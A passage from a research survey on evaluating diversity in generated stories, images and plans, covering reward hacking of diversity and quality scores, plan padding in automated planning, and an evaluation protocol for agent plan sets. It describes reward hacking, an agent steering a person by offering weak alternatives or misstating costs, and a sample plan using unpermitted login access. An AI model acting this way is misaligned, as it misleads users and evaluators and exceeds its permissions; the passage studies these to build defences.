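*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) defines in advance which differences should count. A language model classifies each story by genre, style and tone, and the reward is highest when a group of ten stories is spread evenly over the categories. A story also earns reward for using names of people and places that don't appear in the other stories. It earns either reward only if it passes at least two of three quality checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no commentary about the writing itself.

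The reward for names needed a cap because a model could raise its score by adding names to a story. Suppose a story has four names, two of which appear in all ten stories. Its score for names is (1 − 2/4)⁵, or 0.03. Adding 16 new names would reduce the share of common names from 2/4 to 2/20 and raise the score to 0.59. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore limit the number of names in the calculation to what the original model typically uses. If that number is four, adding the 16 names leaves the score at 0.03.

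They compared their method, DivLM, with DQO and with DDPO, which trains on pairs of answers and gives more weight to unusual ones. For each of 30 prompts, three people rated sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Human rating, quality | Human rating, diversity | Embedding distance | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 | 98.3% |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 | 1.7% |
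| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 | 98.5% |

DDPO had the greatest embedding distance, but fewer than one in fifty of its stories were complete, and people rated its stories as far less diverse than DivLM's. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people may be reluctant to call a set diverse when the individual stories are bad. DQO's stories were good but hardly more varied than those of the original model, which had an embedding distance of 0.125. Settings chosen for other tasks may have hurt DQO's results, but the results are still a reason not to assume that its gains carry over to stories.

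The human ratings are the best independent evidence for any method in this section, but they don't include the original model or show how much of the variety came from the diversity reward. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained the model further on fiction before applying the reward. That first stage raised the average of their four diversity measures from 0.378 to 0.570, and the reward then raised it to 0.705, so almost 60% of the improvement came from the fiction training.

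They also trained a version that rewarded embedding distance instead of their categories. Embedding distance rose from 0.174 to 0.230, but the scores for variety fell from 0.532 to 0.360 in tone and from 0.546 to 0.237 in style. The model learned to write stories that were further apart in the embedding but more alike in ways a reader would notice.

DivLM's categories also leave loopholes. The reward doesn't measure plot, so ten stories with the same plot could earn a high reward if they had different genres, tones and names. A story can also fail one quality check and still receive full credit for diversity. The final model rarely produced such stories, as the high share of complete stories shows.

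### When the quality reward is also unreliable

A quality gate can accept bad outputs if the score it relies on is flawed. *GARDO* addresses this problem for image generators. A developer who wants legible text in images might reward a generator by how well a program can read the text. In one example, a generator trained this way to draw a shop sign produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds. The program could still read the sign, so a gate based on its score would have accepted the images.

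GARDO looks for suspicious rewards by comparing the trained score with two others, one for visual appeal and one for predicted human preference:

uncertainty = (share of images beaten on the trained score) − (average share beaten on the other two scores).

An image that beats 90% of its batch on legibility but only 30% on the other scores has an uncertainty of 0.6. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch, so the rest can move further from the original generator. It then increases the training signal for images that are both good and different from the others. Because the increase can't turn a negative signal into a positive one, bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

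In a small artificial test with several separate regions of high reward, ordinary training with a weak KL penalty converged on too few of them, and a strong penalty kept the reward low. GARDO found all the regions, including one that the original model rarely produced. In image generation, the paper reports less reward hacking and greater diversity on measures held out from training. The two comparison scores are not independent of training, because GARDO used them to help decide which images to penalise.

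An image that exploits a weakness shared by all three scores would have low uncertainty and avoid the penalty. If it also looked different from the rest of its batch, it would get the diversity bonus. The penalty also applies to only a fixed 10% of images, so if a generator exploited the legibility score in half of its images, most of those would go unpenalised.

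## How can the diversity of plans be inflated in automated planning?

In automated planning, programs called planners search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. Unlike most plans that language models write in prose, a formal plan can be checked step by step by a computer, so a set of checked plans can't contain gibberish. But even if every plan works, irrelevant, renamed or reordered actions can still inflate the set's diversity score.

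### Formal plans and the distances between them

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of facts, such as "the parcel is in the van". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For example, unloading a parcel at a hospital requires the van to be there with the parcel inside. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action's preconditions are true when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

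Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, give a general definition of the diverse planning problem. A planner has to find at most k plans, each with a cost no higher than c, and either maximise a diversity value or reach a threshold d. The diversity value is often the APD of the plans, and researchers commonly use three distances:

- *Shared actions.* The action-set distance is 1 − (actions in both plans) / (different actions in either plan).
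- *Visited states.* A program compares the plans' states step by step, adds up the share of facts they have in common at each step, divides by the length of the longer plan and subtracts the result from 1.
- *Causal links.* One action has a causal link to a later one if it makes a precondition of the later action true and no action in between changes that fact. The distance is the share of links that the plans don't have in common.

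The action-set distance ignores the order of actions. A robot can photograph a room before or after cleaning it, and the distance between the two plans is 0, although the photographs will look different.

### Adding actions that do nothing useful

Suppose two plans for delivering a parcel both consist of loading it, driving to the hospital and unloading it. We then add irrelevant actions, such as turning on the radio or opening a window.

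| Plans | Shared actions | All different actions | Action-set distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical plans | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three irrelevant actions added to one plan | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Three different irrelevant actions added to each plan | 3 | 9 | 0.67 |

All of these plans still deliver the parcel, so they pass a validity test. A hundred plans with three irrelevant actions each, none shared between plans, would also have an average distance of 0.67, even though they all make the delivery the same way. With n useful actions and m irrelevant ones in each plan, the distance is 2m / (n + 2m), which approaches 1 as m grows.

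Irrelevant actions can also inflate the state distance, though not in every case. If two plans share the same three steps and one then adds three irrelevant actions, the distance is 0.5, because three of the six steps have no match. If both plans add three irrelevant actions, the program compares the added steps with each other. The states at those steps may differ in only a few facts, so the distance can be close to 0.

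*Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning* (Roberts, Howe and Ray, 2014) found that two existing diversity measures could not identify plans with unnecessary actions or distinguish similar plans. One measure counts the actions that appear in only one of two plans, and the other divides this count by the number of distinct actions in the two plans combined. The first comes from research on changing plans while they are being carried out, where large changes can surprise or irritate people. An unnecessary action matters there, but it doesn't make one plan a real alternative to another.

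They proposed three further measures. Uniqueness discards a plan if it only reorders another plan's actions or adds to them. Overlap is the set of plans that two planners both find. The parsimony ratio compares a plan with the shortest plan that uses only its own actions:

parsimony ratio = (length of the shortest plan) / (length of the original plan).

Uniqueness detects the padding in the second row of the table, because the longer plan contains the shorter one. It does not detect the padding in the third row, where neither plan contains the other. The parsimony ratio is 3/6 for every padded plan, so it detects the padding in both rows.

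Roberts and colleagues then ran four search methods on problems from five planning competition domains and let each method produce up to 1,000 plans per problem. LPG-diffmax and Diversity-A* favour plans that differ from earlier ones. Iterated Tabu A* avoids steps it has already used, and the random walk chooses actions without regard to quality or diversity. The table shows results for Depot, which involves moving crates, and Transport, which involves delivering packages.

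| Method | Unique plans, Depot | Mean parsimony, Depot | Unique plans, Transport | Mean parsimony, Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-diffmax | 99.7% | 0.53 | 100.0% | 0.73 |
| Random walk | 70.4% | 0.74 | 99.1% | 0.74 |
| Iterated Tabu A* | 10.9% | 1.00 | 82.9% | 0.95 |
| Diversity-A* | 2.9% | 0.93 | 37.8% | 0.98 |

LPG-diffmax had the highest share of unique plans in both domains, partly because it discards duplicates during its search. But on average, 47% of the actions in its Depot plans were unnecessary. Some plans in the study had 10 to 30 extra actions, such as lifting a crate and putting it down again. The random walk also produced many unnecessary actions even though it had no reward for diversity, so such a reward is not the only cause.

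In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, favouring shorter plans had mixed effects on the number of unique plans, although they conclude that this preference is central to maximising diversity. Their planner could favour either distance alone or short plans first and distance second. When it also avoided steps from earlier plans, favouring short plans increased the number of unique plans in all five domains (from 543 to 3,995 in Transport). Without that rule, favouring short plans reduced the number in four of the five domains (from 5,743 to 196 in Transport).

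### Telling real alternatives from renamed actions

Another approach compares only the parts of a plan that matter for reaching the goal. *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* (Bryce, 2014) does this with landmarks. A landmark is a fact that every valid plan must make true at some point, or a set of facts of which every valid plan must make at least one true. If every route to a destination goes through junction A, B, C or D, being at one of these junctions is a landmark with four alternatives.

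The landmark distance between two plans is an average over the landmarks that have alternatives. The value for each landmark is the number of alternatives that only one plan uses, divided by the number that at least one uses. The next table applies three distances to examples based on Bryce's. It counts only those causal links that connect two actions.

| Pair of plans | Action-set distance | Causal-link distance | Landmark distance |
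|---|---|---|---|
| Through A, with and without a detour to a dead end | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Through A or through B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through A, with truck 1 or truck 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Through A, by one of two side roads | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the driver goes to A, visits a dead end, returns to A and continues. The action-set distance should be 2/4, not the 2/6 in Bryce's table, because the two plans contain only four different actions between them. The causal-link distance is inflated even more, because the drive back from the dead end now puts the truck at A for the last step, which leaves the plans with no causal links in common.

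Swapping one truck for another can also inflate diversity. The trucks in this example are interchangeable, so the swap only renames the actions. Both plans are equally long and neither has an unnecessary step, so the parsimony ratio can't reveal the problem.

In the last row, the two side roads are different ways to reach A, but LAMA, the planner Bryce used to find landmarks, did not recognise the choice between them as a landmark. A landmark distance of 0 therefore doesn't prove that two plans are essentially the same.

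Bryce built a planner called DLAMA that chooses different landmark alternatives for each plan, and tested it on sets of four plans. In an artificial road network with dead ends, DLAMA reached the maximum landmark distance and action-set distance on every problem and found the shortest plans. A version of LPG that seeks a high action-set distance used unnecessary detours instead. On competition problems, plans often had a high action-set distance but a low landmark distance. Irrelevant or renamed actions could explain this gap, but Bryce acknowledges that landmarks may also miss some real alternatives.

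Padding can also increase landmark distance in road networks where a driver can go to B, return to the start and then go through A. That plan uses both A and B, so its distance from the direct route through A is 1/2, although the visit to B achieves nothing. Bryce notes that extra alternatives can raise or lower the distance and relies on the planner's preference for short plans to discourage them.

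Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, argue that earlier measures lack a theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results on the same plans. They define the distance between plans by how surprising one is to someone who already knows the other. The ideal measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, but no program can compute this in general. They therefore approximate it with the normalised compression distance:

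NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the size of a compressed file and xy is the two plans written one after the other. If each plan compresses to 100 bytes and the two together compress to 120, the distance is 0.2.

Goldman and Kuter found strengths and weaknesses in both the old measures and the new one. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) reports that compression has trouble with differences in how people name objects and write plans. Padding is probably a problem too, because a varied series of irrelevant actions compresses poorly and would raise the distance. A loop that repeats many times compresses well, so it adds little.

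### Letting the evaluator name the differences

Abdelwahed and colleagues also propose behaviour count, a measure that doesn't require a distance between plans. An evaluator chooses the features that matter, and these form the dimensions of a grid, much like the one in quality-diversity optimisation. Each cell is a behaviour, and the behaviour count is the number of cells that contain at least one plan.

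One example compares two sets of three plans for a mission in which rovers collect soil, rock and images. The dimensions are the order of collection and the number of rovers used.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Action-set distance | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| State distance | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Uniqueness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour count | 2 | 3 |

A is more diverse by both distances, but two of its plans collect the samples in the same order with the same number of rovers. B offers more choice to someone who cares about these two features. The count can also be used to explain how plans differ ("this plan uses two rovers"), unlike a distance of 0.81.

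A larger experiment suggests that action-set distance is a poor guide to how many behaviours a set of plans contains. It used Forbid Iterative, a planner that finds a plan, forbids it and its reorderings, and searches again. Across 393 problems, taking the first ten plans for each gave 2,227 behaviours. Choosing ten plans by distance instead gave 2,271, only 2% more. When only the shortest possible plans were allowed, choosing by distance gave slightly fewer behaviours than taking the first ten.

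Abdelwahed and colleagues' planner excludes every plan with a behaviour it has already found. But plan length is one of the dimensions they use to define behaviour, so adding an irrelevant action can create a new behaviour. If the shortest plan has ten actions and the limit is 20, the same plan with zero to ten irrelevant actions added could count as eleven behaviours.

Their results suggest that the planner's advantage doesn't depend on padding. When plans could be up to twice the shortest possible length, it found 558 behaviours on 60 problems, and Forbid Iterative found 433 even when its plans were chosen to maximise the count. When every plan had to have the shortest possible length, which rules out padding, the totals on 150 problems were 1,247 and 973. The lead was close to 30% in both cases. But the planner solved far fewer problems. At the looser limit, it found ten plans for 64 problems,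 compared with 583 for Forbid Iterative.

The risk is greater in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to problems where a simulator calculates the effect of each action. The extended method can plan in settings that are hard to describe with formal rules, such as a puzzle game with falling blocks. For sets of ten plans, the new planner found 537 behaviours on 73 problems, while a simple planner that only avoided repeating plans found 195.

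Most of these problems used plan length and the order of achieving goals as dimensions, with a limit of 1,000 actions. In principle, a 20-action plan could count as 981 behaviours if it were padded to every length up to that limit. The search prevents simple loops by not returning to states it has already visited. But it keeps states in which something new becomes true, and an irrelevant action can easily make something new true.

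On the network security problems, where only the order of goals counted, the planner found nine behaviours across six problems, an average of 1.5 per problem. On a set of Minecraft problems, where plan length also counted, it averaged 9.9. Padding may have caused the difference, but the two sets of problems may also offer different amounts of choice. Recounting the Minecraft behaviours without length would show how much variety remains.

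*Polyscene* generates scenarios, which are sequences of events that an organisation might need to prepare for, and counts two as different only if they lead to different outcomes on factors that an analyst has named. Extra events therefore don't increase the number of different scenarios unless they change one of these factors. In an example based on the oil company Shell, the factors are whether an oil cartel stays coordinated and whether a region is at war, so there are at most four outcomes.

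It also restricts the events. Each action must serve the interests of whoever takes it, respond to something done to them, or lead to an action that does either. It must also connect to the rest of the story, and nobody may act after events have returned to an earlier state. With six countries and a limit of five events, these rules produced eight scenarios, few enough for a person to read in full.

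### What cost bounds and removing unnecessary actions achieve

A cost bound limits how much padding a plan can contain, but it doesn't show which plans are padded. If every action costs 1 and each plan may be up to q times as long as the shortest one, two padded copies of the shortest plan can have an action-set distance of at most (2q − 2) / (2q − 1).

| Limit, relative to the shortest plan | Highest distance between padded copies |
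|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |

A limit of twice the shortest length therefore leaves room for a lot of padding. A stricter limit leaves less, but it can exclude good alternatives. For example, a limit of 1.5 times the shortest length would exclude a route to the hospital that is twice as long, even if it is the only route left when the bridge closes.

Genuinely different plans don't always have much higher costs. In *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, Katz and Sohrabi (2020) used their version of Forbid Iterative to find sets of five plans for 1,143 competition problems. The average action-set distance was about 0.64, and the average quality score was about 0.96, where 1 means the set has the five lowest-cost plans found by any planner in the comparison. Padding therefore can't have raised the plans' costs much above those of the best known plans, though some of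 the distance could come from renamed actions.

A cost bound works poorly when irrelevant actions add little or no cost. In Roberts and colleagues' Transport problems, LPG-diffmax found the lowest-cost plans even though about a quarter of their actions were unnecessary. A plan's cost in Transport is the road distance driven plus one for each loading or unloading, so unnecessary package handling probably added little.

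Requiring every pair of plans to be a minimum distance apart doesn't solve the problem either. It prevents clusters of identical plans, but the padded deliveries are all 0.67 apart, so they would pass the strictest threshold Katz and Sohrabi tested (0.5).

A more direct remedy is to reduce each plan to the shortest valid plan that uses only its own actions before measuring diversity. The padded deliveries all become the same three-action plan, and the distance between them returns to 0. Finding the shortest plan can be as hard as planning itself, and Roberts and colleagues allowed up to two hours for each search. The reduction can also remove useful precautions, such as a check that the bridge is open, if the goal includes only the delivery.

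### What a badly chosen behaviour space hides

Neither remedy helps if the evaluator counts the wrong features. The five routes to the hospital that all cross the same bridge could count as five behaviours if the only dimension is the number of streets. Someone worried about a closure cares about which bridge a route crosses, and by that measure the five routes count as one behaviour.

Plans that differ only in the order in which they achieve their goals can be just as misleading. Ten goals can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a planner planning the delivery of ten parcels to one building could fill a large set of plans by changing only the order of unloading. All of these plans have the same cost and no unnecessary actions.

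A behaviour space can also hide real variety. The space in the rover example records how many rovers a plan uses but not which ones. A plan that uses only the red rover and one that uses only the purple rover can fall in the same cell, even though having both would help if one rover broke down. *Polyscene* similarly counts two scenarios as one if they end in the same war for different reasons, even if an organisation could prevent only one of them.

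An evaluator can make such problems easier to spot by reporting how many values a set covers on each dimension, as Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest for breaking ties. For example, ten plans with ten different lengths but the same order of goals have a behaviour count of 10, and the counts for each dimension show that the plans vary only in length.

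## How should a set of candidate plans from a language model agent be evaluated?

Language model agents write plans in ordinary language or as tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a calendar or a booking service. These plans don't formally list their preconditions and effects, so it is harder to check whether they would work. An agent can also word the same plan in many ways. Because the agent decides which options a person sees, it could surround the plan it prefers with weak alternatives.

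### What current benchmarks measure

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,209 tasks. In one part, a model receives a request and a set of tools and must write a complete plan before acting. A language model judge then decides whether the plan is logically sound, executable and sufficient for the request. The judge has a reference plan, but it should not mark a plan wrong merely for differing from it. A judge that required a match would reject every real alternative. In this part, GPT-5 wrote correct plans for 74.5% of tasks, and GPT-4o for 19.5%.

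Sun and colleagues gave models extra tools that resembled the necessary ones but were useless for the task. The models often added these tools to their plans, and GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%.

A judge's approval doesn't guarantee that a plan will succeed. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan and the model that wrote it revised it once. On 200 tasks for conversational agents, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that counted as correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the average reward for carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. The criticism used the benchmark's own criteria, so a large rise on those criteria was likely.

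*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found almost no relationship between a judge's rating of a plan and success on simulated household tasks. For one model, the correlations in two runs were −0.017 and −0.029. This is a good reason not to treat a judge's rating as the probability that a plan will work. The finding is compatible with the gains from revision, because revising plans can raise average success even if a judge can't predict which tasks will succeed.

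*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested models on 50 planning problems described in ordinary language. A program, rather than a language model judge, checked every action against a formal version of the problem that the models never saw. The best combination of model and prompt solved 77.5% of the solvable problems when it had to write the whole plan in advance. When agents acted step by step, the best result was 40%.

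An evaluator needs to test separately whether a plan can be executed and whether it reaches the goal. Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the complete plans for solvable problems contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. Executable plans could also miss the goal. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45% of the problems but plans that reached the goal for only 25%.

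The models also rarely recognised that a problem had no solution, doing so in only 32 of 360 attempts. An agent with this weakness, if asked for eight plans, might return eight even if it could find only three good ones. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested older models that were not trained to reason at length, so current models may do better.

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests plans for 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. For example, if an agent suggests ironing a wrinkled suit, the user might reply that they have no iron or that they worry about very hot tools. The agent then has to change its plan. Language model judges check whether the plan meets the constraints. They also rate whether it is physically plausible, effective and safe, and whether its tools are available.

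In 91.21% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a plan that met every constraint, but only 34.53% of tasks ended with a plan that also passed the other ratings. The figures for GPT-5 were 89.58% and 67.75%. Many plans therefore avoided everything the user had ruled out but were not good ways to do the job.

These three benchmarks judge one plan at a time, so they measure validity but not diversity. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) does measure diversity, but in 150 artificial scenarios with plans that a program generated using fixed rules and random sampling. Five simulated planners each propose a plan, simulated opponents respond, and the program revises the two most promising plans to counter the strongest responses.

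Across all 150 scenarios, average diversity rose from 0.570 among the first plans to 0.630 among the revised ones, although in one worked example it fell from 0.890 to 0.667. The average rise is hard to interpret because the first sets contain five plans and the revised sets contain two. Each revision also adds an action, and adding different actions to two plans could raise their diversity, as padding does.

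| Benchmark | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Language model judge | Not measured |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Program checks every action | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | Language model judges | Not measured |
| Kapanova and colleagues | Artificial quality scores only | Differences between candidate plans |

### Asking a judge to count different methods

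A language model judge can also compare the diversity of two sets. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare sets of up to 16 answers to the same mathematics or programming problem. They prompted the judge to list the core methods in each set, such as algorithms or proof strategies, and to choose the set with more variety or call a tie. They told it not to count different wording, extra explanation, random guesses or incoherent reasoning as variety.

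This works well against paraphrases and obvious nonsense. But the judge is also instructed to ignore correctness, so a coherent method that can't work still counts. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the correct answers. The table shows their results for programming problems. TraFL is their training method, ESPO is an earlier one, and the base model was trained with neither. Each cell gives the share of problems on which the judge found the first or the second model more diverse.

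| Comparison | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| TraFL and base model | 20.9% and 23.0% | 31.2% and 19.3% |
| ESPO and base model | 14.5% and 44.2% | 31.1% and 34.0% |
| TraFL and ESPO | 45.9% and 12.2% | 38.3% and 26.4% |

When only correct answers count, the base model's large lead over ESPO almost disappears and TraFL overtakes the base model. Much of the base model's extra variety therefore seems to have come from incorrect answers. However, TraFL solved more of these problems, and Ahmadi and colleagues don't describe matching the number of correct answers in the two sets, so having more correct answers could account for part of TraFL's lead.

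The prompt would need changes before it could be used to judge plans. It doesn't count different results from the same method as diversity, which is sensible for mathematics. For plans, however, two deliveries that use the same kind of van but cross different bridges might count as using the same method, even if the user is worried about a bridge closure.

An agent could also describe ordinary plans as "radically different" to influence the judge. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite evidence that language model judges are sensitive to framing and tend to be lenient. An evaluator should therefore remove the plans' titles and any claims about their originality before asking a judge to compare them.

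### What embedding spread adds

Embedding distance takes less computation than a judge and works for large sets. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to compare ways of generating 150 ideas at once. In their most promising method, the model names five broad directions and then writes 30 ideas in each, with an instruction to make every idea stand out. With GPT-5.4, this method raised average distance about as much as generating a full set and then rewriting each idea to differ from others in the set. It used 1.61 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, while the rewriting method used 3.71 times as many.

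Naming directions first may also help with small sets of plans. Ibrahim and colleagues grouped ideas into regions of the embedding and measured how evenly a set covered them. On average, about seven ideas from the five-direction method covered the regions as evenly as 150 ordinary ideas.

But these were slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects, which don't have steps that can fail. A plan to cross an open bridge and a plan to cross a closed one could have almost the same embedding. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether more varied sets help people choose. Embedding spread is therefore more useful for finding similar-looking plans for a judge to compare than for counting the real options in a set.

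### Does more variety make the best plan better?

Variety can help if plans fail for different reasons. Suppose five routes all cross a bridge that has a 20% chance of closing, and nothing else can block them. The chance that at least one route works is 80%. If one of the routes used a second bridge with an independent 20% chance of closing, the chance would rise to 96%. A weaker plan can also improve the set. If the route over the second bridge worked only half of the time, the chance would still rise to 90%.

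Researchers usually measure the success of several attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *GuidedSampling* (2025) uses it to compare a method for finding varied solutions with repeated sampling. If c of n sampled answers are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four correct plans among eight, a random choice of three includes a correct plan with a probability of 1 − 4/56, or about 93%. This value is the same whether the four correct plans are different or identical, so pass@k doesn't measure diversity directly.

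Some evidence links diversity to pass@k. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reviews research in which reinforcement learning improved a model's first attempt but usually made its answers less diverse and lowered pass@k. In the experiments by Ahmadi and colleagues, TraFL improved pass@k and gave more varied correct answers than the base model. But these results come from mathematics and programming, and training changed more than diversity, so they don't show that more varied plans would make an agent succeed more often.

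Results for agents are harder to interpret because methods that use several plans often get more attempts. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found that choosing the best planning method for each task once the results were known beat using any single method for every task. The paper treats that result as an upper limit because trying every method also gives an agent several chances at each task.

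More alternatives can make results worse if the agent chooses badly among them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes several ways to continue a plan, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a simple prompt but lowered the success rate of three of the four models, including GPT-4o, whose rate fell from 57.5% to 42.5%.

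Agents may also not follow their plans closely. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) gives teams of agents either repeatedly sampled plans or plans that a manager was told to make different. It describes these plans as more like high-level thoughts than strict instructions. Two teams with different plans could therefore take the same actions, so an evaluator who wants to know whether variety helped should compare the teams' actions as well as their plans.

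### Weak alternatives that favour one plan

An agent could influence a decision by offering its preferred plan alongside several worse ones. For example, it might suggest a £60 delivery that takes an hour and four similar deliveries that cost more and take longer. All five plans work, so a validity test would accept them. A person might then approve the £60 delivery without asking whether the agent left out a better option.

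This is possible but has not been observed. The benchmarks by Sun, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Liu and their colleagues can't detect it because they evaluate plans individually, and the plans in AdvPlan-Bench don't come from a live model.

Weak alternatives can also affect which plan is chosen automatically. AdvPlan-Bench picks a plan by a score that includes quality, resistance to opponents and how much the plan adds to the set's diversity. Suppose an evaluator measures a plan's added diversity by its average distance from the others, and the set contains only plans X and Y, which are 0.9 apart. Both get 0.9 for diversity. If an agent that prefers X adds three copies of Y, X still gets 0.9, but Y's average falls to 0.9/4, or about 0.23. X now has an advantage although neither plan has changed. Merging equivalent plans before scoring them would prevent this.

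An evaluator can look for weak alternatives by checking whether another plan in the set is at least as good on everything that matters to the user and better on something. Random sampling can also produce weak plans, so their presence is not evidence of manipulation. When Kapanova and colleagues randomly sampled eight responses for the simulated opponent, an average of only 2.17 passed this kind of test on quality and coherence.

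This check also cannot reveal a good plan that the agent left out. To find one, an evaluator needs plans from another source, such as a second agent or a person who knows the task.

### A protocol for eight plans

The following protocol combines these methods and is not an established standard. Its parts have some support, but the studies above don't test the protocol as a whole.

Suppose a clinic asks an agent for eight plans for sending blood samples to a hospital across a river. The samples have to stay cold and arrive by 5 pm, and delivery can cost at most £100.

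**1. The evaluator sets the same limits for every agent.** Each agent may return up to a fixed number of plans, here eight, and has a fixed limit on tokens and tool calls. Discarded drafts count towards that limit. Agents may return fewer than eight plans, because requiring eight would encourage them to add bad ones, but the evaluator still divides the number of valid plans by eight to get the valid share.

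**2. Test each plan.** A plan has to pass four tests:

- *Feasibility.* Every tool exists, and every action is possible when the agent reaches it.
- *Goal.* The samples arrive at the hospital.
- *Constraints.* They arrive cold, on time and within the cost limit.
- *Permission.* The agent is allowed to take every action.

The evaluator should test permission separately from feasibility, because a plan may be feasible only through access that the agent shouldn't use. A program can check tool names, costs and access rights, and an evaluator can try some actions in a simulation. A judge or a person has to assess the rest. The evaluator should also check costs and arrival times independently, because an agent could misstate them to make its preferred plan look better.

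| Plan | Cost | Arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Book a refrigerated van over the north bridge | £60 | 3:30 pm | Admissible |
| B. Make the same booking, in other words, and check the weather | £60 | 3:30 pm | Admissible |
| C. Send a nurse with a cool box on the ferry | £15 | 4:15 pm | Admissible |
| D. Book a refrigerated van from a second firm over the north bridge | £95 | 4:30 pm | Admissible |
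| E. Book a drone with a tool that the agent doesn't have | £40 | 3:00 pm | Not feasible |
| F. Leave the box at the ferry terminal with nobody to collect it | £10 | Never | Misses the goal |
| G. Send a motorcycle courier without a cool box | £25 | 3:15 pm | Breaks a constraint |
| H. Log in as a hospital dispatcher and order the hospital's van | £0 | 3:45 pm | No permission |

The valid share is 4/8, or 50%.

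**3. Merge equivalent plans.** The evaluator reduces each admissible plan to its actions and removes actions that don't affect the result. Nothing in plan B depends on the weather, so the evaluator removes the weather check, which makes B the same as A. A language model judge can then compare plans that still differ in wording. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly uses a judge to merge equivalent mathematical models before counting the distinct ones.

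Useful precautions should stay in a plan, such as calling the ferry company when the plan is to take the van if the ferry isn't running. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and that impossible actions caused most of their failures. A protocol that treated all checks as padding would penalise agents for avoiding impossible actions.

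**4. The evaluator counts the distinct admissible plans.** A and B count as one plan, so the set has three distinct plans (A, C and D). If the clinic cares only about which crossing a plan uses, A and D also count as one, and the total is two. The evaluator should therefore decide which differences matter before seeing the plans.

**5. Usefulness to the person choosing.** AdaPlanBench's hidden constraints suggest a way to measure this. The evaluator lists plausible changes that the agent didn't know about and checks whether at least one plan still works after each.

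| Change | A alone | A and D | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north bridge closes | No | No | Yes |
| The first van firm cancels | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ferry stops running | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cost limit falls to £50 | No | No | Yes |

Plan A covers one of the four changes. Adding D raises the total to two, while adding C instead raises it to all four, so D adds no coverage once the set includes A and C. D is also slower and more expensive than both, which makes it a weak alternative here, although it would help if the first firm cancelled on a day when the ferry wasn't running.

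The evaluator then reports that half of the plans were valid, three were distinct and the set covered all four changes. Asking people to choose from the set is also useful, because a list of changes can't show whether they understand the options or find eight plans too many to read.

### Control sets that should earn no credit

An evaluator can test the protocol on control sets that contain only one useful plan. Each set below starts with plan A, followed by seven entries that add no useful alternative. The table shows the results the protocol should give.

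| Control set | Valid share | Distinct admissible plans | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded: A with different irrelevant actions | 100% | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Paraphrased: A in different words | 100% | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Nonsensical: A and seven impossible plans | 12.5% | 1 | 1 of 4 |

If any of these sets gets a distinct count above 1, the protocol is counting padding, wording or nonsense as diversity. The nonsensical plans should be fluent and use real tool names, because a judge could reject random characters without understanding the task.

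If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of impossible plans, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of seven impossible plans is about 52%. An evaluator should therefore use many control sets and report how often these sets get extra credit.

A protocol that merged all plans into one would pass all three controls, so the evaluator also needs sets of plans that are known to be different. For example, plans A and C must count as two.

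The controls themselves are also worth testing. Kapanova and colleagues checked whether describing a scenario differently changed their results and found a difference of exactly zero, because their program had stored the description but never used it to generate plans. Without this test, they could easily have concluded that the plans were robust to changes in framing.

### When the protocol costs too much

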